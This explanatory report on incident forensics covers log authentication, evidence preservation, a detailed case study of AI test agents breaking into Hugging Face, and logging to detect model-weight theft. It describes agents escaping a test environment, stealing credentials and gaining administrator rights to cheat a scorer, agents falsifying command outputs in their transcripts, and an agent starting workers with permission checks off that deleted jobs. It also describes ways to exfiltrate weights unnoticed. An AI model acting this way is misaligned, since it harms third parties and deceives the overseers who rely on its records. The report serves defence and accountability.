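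The main objection to these requests is that they are so easy to make. Providers copy users' account information in response to them every day, according to Tadayon's *Preservation Requests and the Fourth Amendment*, which examines the practice under the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A provider may copy a person's private messages before any judge has considered whether there is good reason to suspect that person. The objection seems much stronger for the contents of a mailbox than for a record of which customer had a particular port, and investigators of an intrusion often need only the port record.

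### How courts authenticate machine records

According to RFC 3227, computer evidence should be admissible under the court's rules, authentic, complete, reliable, and believable to people who aren't experts.

US federal courts have a fairly low standard for authenticating evidence. The party offering a log must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the log is what the party says it is. The party can do this by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has usually been enough, so that person doesn't have to testify unless the other side raises a real challenge. A similar certificate can authenticate a copy of a disk or file, normally by showing that the copy's hash matches the original's.

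US courts generally don't treat purely machine-made records as hearsay, because the hearsay rule concerns statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to map coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. If a log contains something a person wrote, such as an analyst's notes, the company usually has to show that it keeps such records as a regular part of its business, or rely on another hearsay exception.

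*Mandato* (2026), a design for AI agent logs, points out that under EU law, courts presume a log's data has not changed if the operator has its digests sealed or timestamped by an officially approved provider. The other side then has to show otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover whether the original entry was true. *Mandato* also says that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, but by Zhao's argument, this check can't cover actions that never reached the log.

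A company without any of this cryptography can still use its logs in court. Tamper-evidence mostly affects how much weight a log carries if the other side suggests that someone changed it. An authentic log also does not settle who was responsible. In the hypothetical case of Dana's stolen session, a court could accept every record and still have to decide whether Dana or an intruder was using her account.

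### Restoring service without losing the evidence

After an intrusion, the company also wants its systems working again. RFC 3227 observed in 2002 that reinstalling a computer had become much easier but preserving evidence had not, so people were even more tempted to reinstall. A hospital that can't see its patients' records should plainly restore the system first, even if that destroys evidence. But a company that reinstalls everything without learning how the intruder got in may leave the same route open.

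Preserving evidence conflicts most with restoring service when the only evidence is on the machine that has to go back into use. Copying a 2 TB disk at 150 MB a second takes almost four hours. If the company has a spare disk, it can remove the original, label it, and reinstall on the spare within minutes. Virtual machines are even easier to preserve, because a snapshot can often capture both disk and memory while the machine is running. The company can then build a clean replacement and keep the old machine isolated.

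A company cannot preserve everything in a large intrusion. The machines most worth preserving are usually the first one known to be compromised, any server that holds passwords or keys, and the one from which data left the network. The company can rebuild the others after saving their logs and, if there is time, their memory.

Containment raises a similar problem. If the company blocks the intruder at once, it limits the theft but may never learn which other machines they control. Watching for a few days may reveal all of those machines, but the company risks losing more data in the meantime. This is easier to justify when the intruder has been in the network for a year than when they are copying the customer database. Lawyers and senior managers should take part in the decision.

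Most of these choices are easier for a company that sends each machine's logs to a separate system as they are written. It can reinstall a server immediately and lose only the evidence in its memory and on its disk, because the records of logins, programs and connections are stored elsewhere. If those records exist only on the server, the company has to choose between preserving them and restoring service quickly.

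## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: reconstructing and attributing an attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands on a computer, without a person choosing each step. Hugging Face had good evidence of what the agents had done but did not know whose they were. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the break-in. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

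The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to cheat.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, and a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the timeline's summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters, that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

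Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on a machine that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left a code-running service open to the internet, and the agents used it as their base. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Modal itself was not breached. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this service, then matched them with records from its own programming interface and the machines that process datasets.

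Matching the sandbox logs against Hugging Face's records was important because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have altered its logs. But Hugging Face's records could confirm only the actions that reached its systems, so they probably contained nothing to match for much of 9 and 10 July, when the agents were mostly preparing.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for the same period differ. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, Hugging Face has the agents running commands with full control of the sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first commands there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's records of those hours are incomplete, though different definitions of full control could also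 explain some of the discrepancy.

The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds. According to OpenAI's report, secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 that morning, so the agents were inside for a little under 58 hours. Even a seven-day log retention period would have covered that. But the evidence was spread across several organisations, and some of it was on a rented machine that its owner could have shut down or wiped at any time.

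OpenAI later found that agents in unrelated training work had used exposed Hugging Face user credentials in May. It has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. An investigator checking Hugging Face's logs on 20 July would have needed records going back at least 55 days to see even the most recent of the May activity.

Hugging Face also used its records to work out what the agents had not done. According to noze, network flow logs ruled out bulk copying of an internal database the agents had read, and published software packages still matched their expected digests. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym.

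A review of source code after an intrusion can miss changes that have since been deleted. According to noze, the review of Hugging Face's code found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, but that the branch was deleted and the change was never merged. These accounts can both be true if the review covered only the code and branches that remained afterwards. In that case, only a log of past activity would show that the deleted branch had existed.

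### Analysing the logs with AI

An investigator who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need more than seven 40-hour weeks. Hugging Face instead ran AI agents over the log to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company said this analysis took hours instead of days.

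Nobody did the same work by hand, so Hugging Face's estimate isn't a measured comparison. The detailed timeline also took another 11 days to appear. There is stronger evidence that AI found things a simple search would have missed. The agents had encrypted much of their data, and an ordinary scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The encryption key was scattered through the logs, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary by a maker of AI software. With the model's help, investigators recovered the key and found the remaining secrets.

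AI was less successful at alerting staff to the attack. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited an AI system that sorts security alerts with detecting the attack. According to the company's later timeline, the system had picked up signals but had not rated them serious enough to page the on-call staff, which delayed the company's response over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

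The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with Claude Opus and Fable, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. These models refused much of the work because Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The agents that carried out the attack had run with reduced safeguards, so in this case the restrictions hindered only the defenders.

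Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside Hugging Face's systems. A company that pastes raw logs into an outside service during an investigation may be giving that service working passwords.

Outside researchers who later went to OpenAI's offices to examine the incident had the same trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safeguards at first hindered their work, and OpenAI had to give them a version without the cybersecurity restrictions.

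Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but it didn't argue that hosted models should drop their safeguards. To prepare the model, the security team should test it on logs and malicious files from an old case, check that it can read the company's log formats, and make sure the hardware can handle a large investigation. The team should also isolate the model from working systems, because the logs will contain text written by the attacker, which may influence the model.

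A small company that lacks suitable hardware could arrange in advance for an incident response firm to supply the model, or apply to a hosted provider for vetted access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, only after the attack. Vetted access solves the problem of refusals, but the company still has to send its data to the provider.

### The two revoked credentials

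The model behind the attack was an unreleased one that its own developer was testing. Hugging Face did not know this on 16 July and suggested two possibilities, neither of which fits: a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Discloses the attack, without knowing who was responsible | Has not connected its agents with the attack |
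| 17 July | Receives a query from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | No recorded step | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Says it has already revoked two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to revoke them |
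| 21 July | Publicly thanks OpenAI for its collaboration | Announces that its models were responsible |

The dates for OpenAI come from its August report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts the first contact on 16 July instead.

OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the August report, the 19 July alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, not their intrusion at Hugging Face, which had shut them out six days earlier. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what they had done.

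The alert led responders to a storage account that the agents had been using at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The responders preserved the files there, removed them from public view, and found the Hugging Face credentials among them. Deleting the files to limit the damage would have destroyed the evidence that connected the two investigations.

A credential such as an access token is excellent linking evidence. Services normally generate tokens at random and make them long enough that two will not match by accident, so if two organisations hold the same token, it almost certainly has the same origin. Internet addresses and user agents are much weaker links.

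That doesn't prove the same intruder took it. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI's account of the match doesn't specify whether the two revoked credentials were among those 14 or came from inside Hugging Face's systems. The match would be much stronger evidence if they came from inside. The report says only that the match made a shared incident "possible".

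Two further matches strengthened the attribution considerably. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server that the agents had used. Another intruder might have found the same leaked credentials, but it's very hard to see why they would also have used the same storage account and left traces of an OpenAI server.

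All of this depended on both companies having kept the right records. Hugging Face had to know which credentials the intruder had taken and which it had revoked because of the attack. A company that revokes tokens in a hurry should therefore record each one's identifier and when and why it was revoked. It can store a hash instead of the token, so that another victim can check for a match without either side revealing a working credential. An ordinary hash is safe enough for a long random token.

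The companies might have made the connection sooner. They were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Hugging Face's disclosure the day before had described the attack in general terms and listed no indicators of compromise. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname and published it then, somebody at OpenAI might have recognised it that day. Publishing indicators can expose other victims or alert an intruder who is still active, but sharing them privately on 17 July would have avoided most of those risks.

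### What each company could establish

Hugging Face reached only the first of Lin's three levels of attribution, identifying the machine, which was the sandbox on Modal. The second level is the person at the keyboard, but in this case a model was acting instead, and Hugging Face could not tell which one. The third is the party ultimately responsible, which was OpenAI. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI from the hostname, depending on how recognisable it was and when the investigators noticed it. But a hostname in an attacker's files is weak evidence on its own, because an intruder could have put it there to blame OpenAI or could have broken into OpenAI's server first.

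OpenAI was in a better position because it had transcripts of the agents' runs, which record the commands they issued, the results and the reasoning in between. It could probably have established from these alone that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, if anyone had known to look. But it could not establish whether the intruders had changed anything that Hugging Face's users rely on, or which stolen credentials still worked.

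The transcripts also corrected errors in Hugging Face's account that its own logs could not. In its July timeline, Hugging Face described "the agent" and concluded that it wanted to steal the test's solutions, a sensible inference given that the intruder had opened five datasets of challenges and solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside study of the incident, found that roughly 700 agents took part. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

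Investigators of an ordinary intrusion never get a written record of the intruder's reasoning, and the party responsible rarely contacts them. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, which might eventually have compelled other companies to hand over records. But if a criminal group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody would have had both the matching credentials and an interest in revoking them.

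A wrong attribution in those first days could have had serious consequences. Schneier thought the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, a possibility that the public evidence did not rule out between 16 and 20 July.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the outside study. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an internal OpenAI server.

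About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which show an agent running one command when it had actually run another. Using an automated search, the researchers found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

All the falsification that Wijk and colleagues saw consisted of small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But 7% is best read as a minimum, because the search missed several cases that the researchers came across in other ways, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

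OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. Perhaps OpenAI has another log that the agents couldn't affect, or perhaps it means that the log accurately stored the false data it received. In the second case, tamper-evident logging would not have helped, because it protects a record only after the system has written it.

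The false entries barely weaken the attribution, because Hugging Face's logs, the sandbox logs and the credentials all support it independently. They cast more doubt on claims that rest on the transcripts alone, such as what a particular agent did inside OpenAI's systems.

The transcripts also had more ordinary defects. They gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated these times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To measure the gaps, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded they had a bit more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for 7 to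 13 July.

The copy of the messages dates from 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the systems that held the originals, so they could have edited or deleted some messages before they were copied. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because every attempt to do so that they saw had failed, but they couldn't rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have removed most of that doubt.

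Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the researchers also had to use AI for most of the reading. Their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. GLM-5.2 may have made similar mistakes for Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could check some of the results against its platform logs.

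### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI decided which dates the researchers would cover. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) instead wrote that they were asked to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and the end date because that was when the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened.

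The agreement limited the study to seven questions about the agents and the test. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published study. The researchers reported that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but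 they stood by their findings.

To OpenAI's credit, it invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps, though it had planned only a single two-day visit. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it chose through a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set led to substantial revisions.

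The terms seem reasonable for a study of how the agents behaved, but they leave the attribution largely unexamined. The researchers did not check OpenAI's account of 17 to 20 July and did not see its report before publication. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was retained as an expert to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face can confirm its half of the exchange on 20 July. The public has only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew before then and which of their own records they had already seen.

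## What an AI developer must record about its model weights

OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their investigations because both had found the same stolen credentials. A theft of model weights might leave the victim with much less evidence. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The original files stay in place, so the developer won't notice anything missing. Unless the thief publishes the copy or uses it in a recognisable way, the only evidence of the theft may be in the developer's logs.

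### Where the weights go

A developer usually has several copies of a model's weights to guard. During training, the system saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights so far) at regular intervals, in case a machine fails. Checkpoints from the end of a run may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. After training, the developer copies the model to long-term storage, to the machines that test it, and to the many machines that answer customers' requests. Some of the machines in this last group may belong to a cloud provider.

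| Stage | What happens to the weights | Records an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The system saves checkpoints | When and where each checkpoint appeared, which training run produced it, and its hash |
| Storage | Staff and programs make copies and backups | The location of every copy, each read, and each change to who may read it |
| Evaluation | Researchers and AI agents load the model to test or study it | The person or agent behind each request, the reason, the approver and the machine |
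| Serving | Many machines load the model and hold it in memory | Each release of a decryption key, the machine's identity and software, and all data leaving the environment |
| Outside cloud | The same happens on a provider's machines | The records above, plus the provider's own staff's physical and remote access |
| Partner | Another organisation receives a copy or runs the model | What it received, who approved this, and its own access logs |
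| Deletion | The developer removes old copies | Which copies went, when, how and on whose authority, including backups |

After the last stage, the developer should delete the files but keep the records about them. If a stolen copy turns up two years later, investigators will still need to know who could read the original.

### An inventory of every copy

Each copy of the weights needs an inventory entry that records its location, owner, purpose, hash and the copy it came from. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act, covers some of this. Signatories agree to keep a secure registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, though the code doesn't mention hashes. They also agree to set up alerts for when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't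 manage.

*Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells of a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, lists additional copies that are not properly monitored among the ways weights become vulnerable. An inventory that staff fill in by hand will miss these copies, so the developer should regularly compare it with what its storage systems contain.

A hash identifies an exact file, so if an engineer converts the weights from two bytes per number to one, or splits them into files of a different size, every hash changes although the model is almost the same. The inventory therefore has to record where each copy came from. A thief can convert the files too, and investigators would then have to recognise the model by fingerprints in its behaviour or structure.

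Hashing 1 TB at 2 GB per second takes a little over eight minutes, so a developer has time to recheck its copies. Each check reads the weights again, so the developer should log it.

### Reads, keys and machines

If the developer encrypts its stored weights, a thief needs both the files and the key. In a well-designed system, a separate key service holds the key, and loading the model leaves a trail:

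1. A person, a scheduling program or an AI agent asks to load the model on a particular machine. The system logs the requester, the reason and any approval.
2. The machine's security hardware signs a statement of the machine's identity and a digest of the software it has started. This step is known as attestation.
3. The key service compares the statement with its list of approved machines and software, then releases the key or refuses. It logs the statement and the decision.
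4. The machine reads the encrypted files, and the storage service logs each read with the number of bytes.
5. The machine decrypts the weights into its memory and starts work.

The key-release log is probably the most useful of these records, because a machine may request the key only once each time it starts but make hundreds of reads. Refused requests are also worth keeping, since one from a machine with unapproved software may be the first sign of an intruder.

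An intruder who steals the key can decrypt the files elsewhere without producing a key-release record, much as Storm-0558 could forge tokens without logging in. Hogan Lovells' summary includes key theft among RAND's attack methods. The remaining evidence might be the copying of the encrypted files, so the developer should log reads of those files even though they are useless without the key.

The trail also becomes much weaker once the weights are in memory, because a program on the machine could copy them from there without another read or key release. The EU code asks developers to decrypt weights only into memory that doesn't keep its contents, and to use hardware-protected environments where appropriate. However, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor,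 and that commercial products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. They also warn that an intruder might get the weights out by combining several authorised operations, in which case a log of approved software would look normal.

When an AI agent asks for the weights, the log should identify the agent, any agent that started it, and the person whose task they were working on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own report, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring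 record to confirm this.

No weights were stolen in the incident, but the same gap would be much more serious in a theft, because an agent that only copied a file would not have drawn attention to itself by deleting other people's work. The access system should also write its own log, because some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their transcripts.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

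The time needed to send a model out of the network is its size divided by the transfer rate:

t = N × b / r

N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), b is the number of bytes that store each one, and r is the transfer rate in bytes per second. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each is 1 TB. Transferring it out takes 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) at 100 MB per second, or 90 days at 128.6 kB per second.

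| | Fast theft | Slow theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 100 MB per second | 128.6 kB per second |
| Time to send 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 90 days |
| Sent in a day | The whole model | 11.1 GB |
| Records most likely to reveal it | Flow records and alarms for a sudden rise in outgoing data, alongside a recent read of the weights | Totals of outgoing data over several months, alongside a much older read |
| What 30 days of logs contain when the transfer ends | The whole theft | The last third of the transfer, and perhaps no read of the weights |

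The fast theft should be easy to see on machines that mostly send text. If a token of text averages four bytes, a service that produces a million tokens per second sends about 4 MB of text per second. The fast theft would add 100 MB per second, which is 25 times that amount. The slow theft would add about 3%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary rise in use.

Routers that record only 1 packet in 1,000 would still record about 7,400 packets from the slow theft each day. But if the thief spreads the traffic across 1,000 outside addresses, each receives only 11 MB a day, which probably won't trigger an alarm that checks each address separately. To detect this, the developer needs a running total of all data leaving the environment and a good estimate of how much should have left.

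Short log retention does the most damage when the theft is slow. Suppose the thief copies the weights to a compromised machine on the first day, then sends them out over 90 days. If the developer discovers this on the last day and has 30 days of logs, it will find about 333 GB of outgoing data and no record of the original read. Investigators might conclude that the thief had only a third of the model, or never realise that the data was weights. If the developer discovers the theft four months after the transfer ended, even 180 days of logs will not cover the first month, including the read.

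A thief can also compress the model before taking it, a danger that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) addresses. If the model were still good enough to use after tenfold compression, the formula would give nine days instead of 90. Because 1 TB fits on a portable drive, the developer also needs records of removable media and of every disk that leaves the building.

A developer can use the formula in reverse to set a limit on outgoing data. With a limit of 128.6 kB per second, sending 1 TB over the network would take at least 90 days, but a busy service couldn't work within that limit. Raising it to 4 MB per second would leave room for the million tokens, but a thief who managed to use all of that capacity could take the model in under three days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* cites a 2024 suggestion by Greenblatt to compress the model's replies, which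 would allow a lower limit.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving a serving machine must match an incoming request. A log of these matches would be valuable evidence because any unmatched message is suspicious. An intruder could evade the rule by sending requests and hiding pieces of the weights in the replies, so the paper combines the rule with checks on traffic and user identity.

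### Finding one malicious read among thousands

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for unusually large downloads from the model registry, the system that stores and tracks versions of a model. It also recommends watching for test versions promoted to production without authority, and for privileged access followed by a similar rise in outgoing traffic.

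These checks would probably catch an employee who downloaded the weights to a laptop and uploaded them the same evening. They are less useful on a serving cluster, where every machine routinely downloads the full model. Comparing reads with traffic also works badly if the traffic is spread over three months.

Suppose a developer serves its model from 2,000 groups of machines, and each group restarts once a day on average, reading the complete weights each time. The log then contains about 2,000 complete reads a day. A thief who copies the weights adds one more, but the daily total normally varies by more than that, so counting reads won't reveal the theft.

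Matching reads of the weights against other records works better. For a legitimate read, the records should also show the scheduler starting a machine, a key release to that machine, and customer traffic from it soon afterwards. A read with none of these records deserves investigation. Microsoft found the forged tokens of 2023 in a similar way.

This is practical only if the logs are fairly complete. If missing entries and clock errors leave 1% of legitimate reads without a match, analysts will have 20 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, they will have two, which a small team could check.

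An intruder who takes over a machine that is already serving the model doesn't need to read the weights from storage again. The storage and key logs will then look normal, so investigators will depend on the machine's process records and on records of the data leaving it. This is the hardest case, and better storage logs help very little with it.

Reducing the number of legitimate reads outside the serving cluster would help. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety plans, mentions a possible pilot in which staff would do all their work with models, including research and training, through a programming interface instead of using the raw weights directly. Any direct read by a person would then stand out. Anthropic listed the pilot as a candidate in February 2026 but chose two other projects.

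### How long to keep the records of one model

The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted access logs for each signing key to be kept for the key's active life plus at least two years. The same reasoning applies to weights, but the end date is harder to set because a company can't disable a stolen model the way it can set its systems to reject a stolen key. The thief can run the model for as long as they have suitable hardware.

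A developer could reasonably stop keeping these logs once anyone can download a model that is at least as capable, because the stolen copy then gives the thief little advantage. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a model with public weights is more capable. The code's security measures also end when the developer securely deletes the weights. That makes sense for guarding files but would be a bad rule for logs, because the thief would still have a copy.

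Suppose that training a hypothetical model produces the first checkpoint worth stealing on 1 March 2026, and the developer releases the model to customers in June. On 1 September 2027, the developer judges that freely available models have overtaken it. Allowing two more years to discover any misuse, the developer should keep its records of the model's inventory, reads, key releases and outgoing traffic until 1 September 2029. The oldest records would be kept for three and a half years.

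A developer that followed the new US federal minimum of one year would delete the first records on 1 March 2027, while its model was still ahead of every public model. The 2027 date is a judgement, and a model that public ones have overtaken could still be dangerous if they lack one of its skills, such as helping with biological weapons. Someone should review the date before the records are deleted, and any suspicion of theft should stop the deletion.

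### What standards and developers promise

Most discussion of weight security goes back to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. According to a page of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identified 38 attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, which Security Level 5 (SL5) might plausibly stop.

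Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in "enclaves" that run only signed code, inside a network with no outside connections, and would require two people to authorise critical operations. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, whose movements can be recorded for investigators.

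The draft says much less about logs. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, but has no section from the audit and accountability family, which covers event logging and retention. The draft leaves this family out because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, though it says that many other controls are necessary. But logging also requires early decisions, because a developer can't create records of a model's training afterwards.

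The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse it. None of this is evidence that any developer has built such a system.

The EU code requires more documentation of incidents than of everyday access. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best estimate of them, and the chain of events. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. The code states that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone notices an incident, but its list of measures for protecting weights sets no retention period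 for access logs. When a signatory writes its report, it may therefore no longer have the logs that show how a theft began.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own measures. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing data from the environments that hold weights, centralised logging of security events, and alerts for suspicious activity. Employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Each request should produce a good record of who wanted access and why. Anthropic had recommended much the same access controls to other developers in its 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*. Partners that run the models must also keep audit logs. The 2025 report's description of this monitoring doesn't state how long Anthropic or its partners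 keep any of these records.

Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* later cited Anthropic as a company that used such limits as a strong guarantee, which goes further than Anthropic's description. The measure is hard to judge without a figure, because stealing the same weights could take an afternoon at 100 MB per second or three months at 129 kB per second.

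By August 2026, Anthropic had listed ten controls on weights, including the data limits, two-person approval and centralised monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the public version of the risk report redacts caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders can't tell whether the logging has a serious gap. Anthropic says that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and that no leading developer can currently stop such states. Its 2025 report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, and their reads would look the most ordinary in a log.

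In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search them for threats from insiders, "both human and AI". Achieving this would be a major improvement, but the goal implies that the records were not yet comprehensive in October 2026. In its scaling policy, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public but "not hard commitments".

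METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. The controls in OpenAI's 2025 framework include continuous monitoring of security logs, and Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Neither description specifies which reads of the weights are logged or how long the logs are kept. Both companies have signed the EU code, so its registry of copies is probably their clearest commitment on this subject.

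### Evidence of what developers actually do

Public evidence of what developers do is much scarcer than their promises. Most of it comes from incidents, which mainly concern records other than weight-access logs. OpenAI's transcripts from July 2026 lacked times for individual actions. At Anthropic, a setting that switched off safety filters for outside contractors also stopped the company from logging what the filters would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months. Neither case proves that weight-access logs have similar faults, but both companies had strong reasons to keep good records and still had gaps.

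In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that nobody took weights. The claim about weights is very plausible, because using a model through an interface doesn't give someone its files. But its reliability depends on records that the public can't inspect.

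The most contested records are those for weights held in other companies' clouds. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could extract the weights from machines in their own data centres if a senior executive ordered it. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to have tamper-proof logs of who physically entered, or any way to confirm that the provider's logs were accurate. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company's protections extend to every place it deploys its models, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. A colleague added that the RSP did not cover this scenario.

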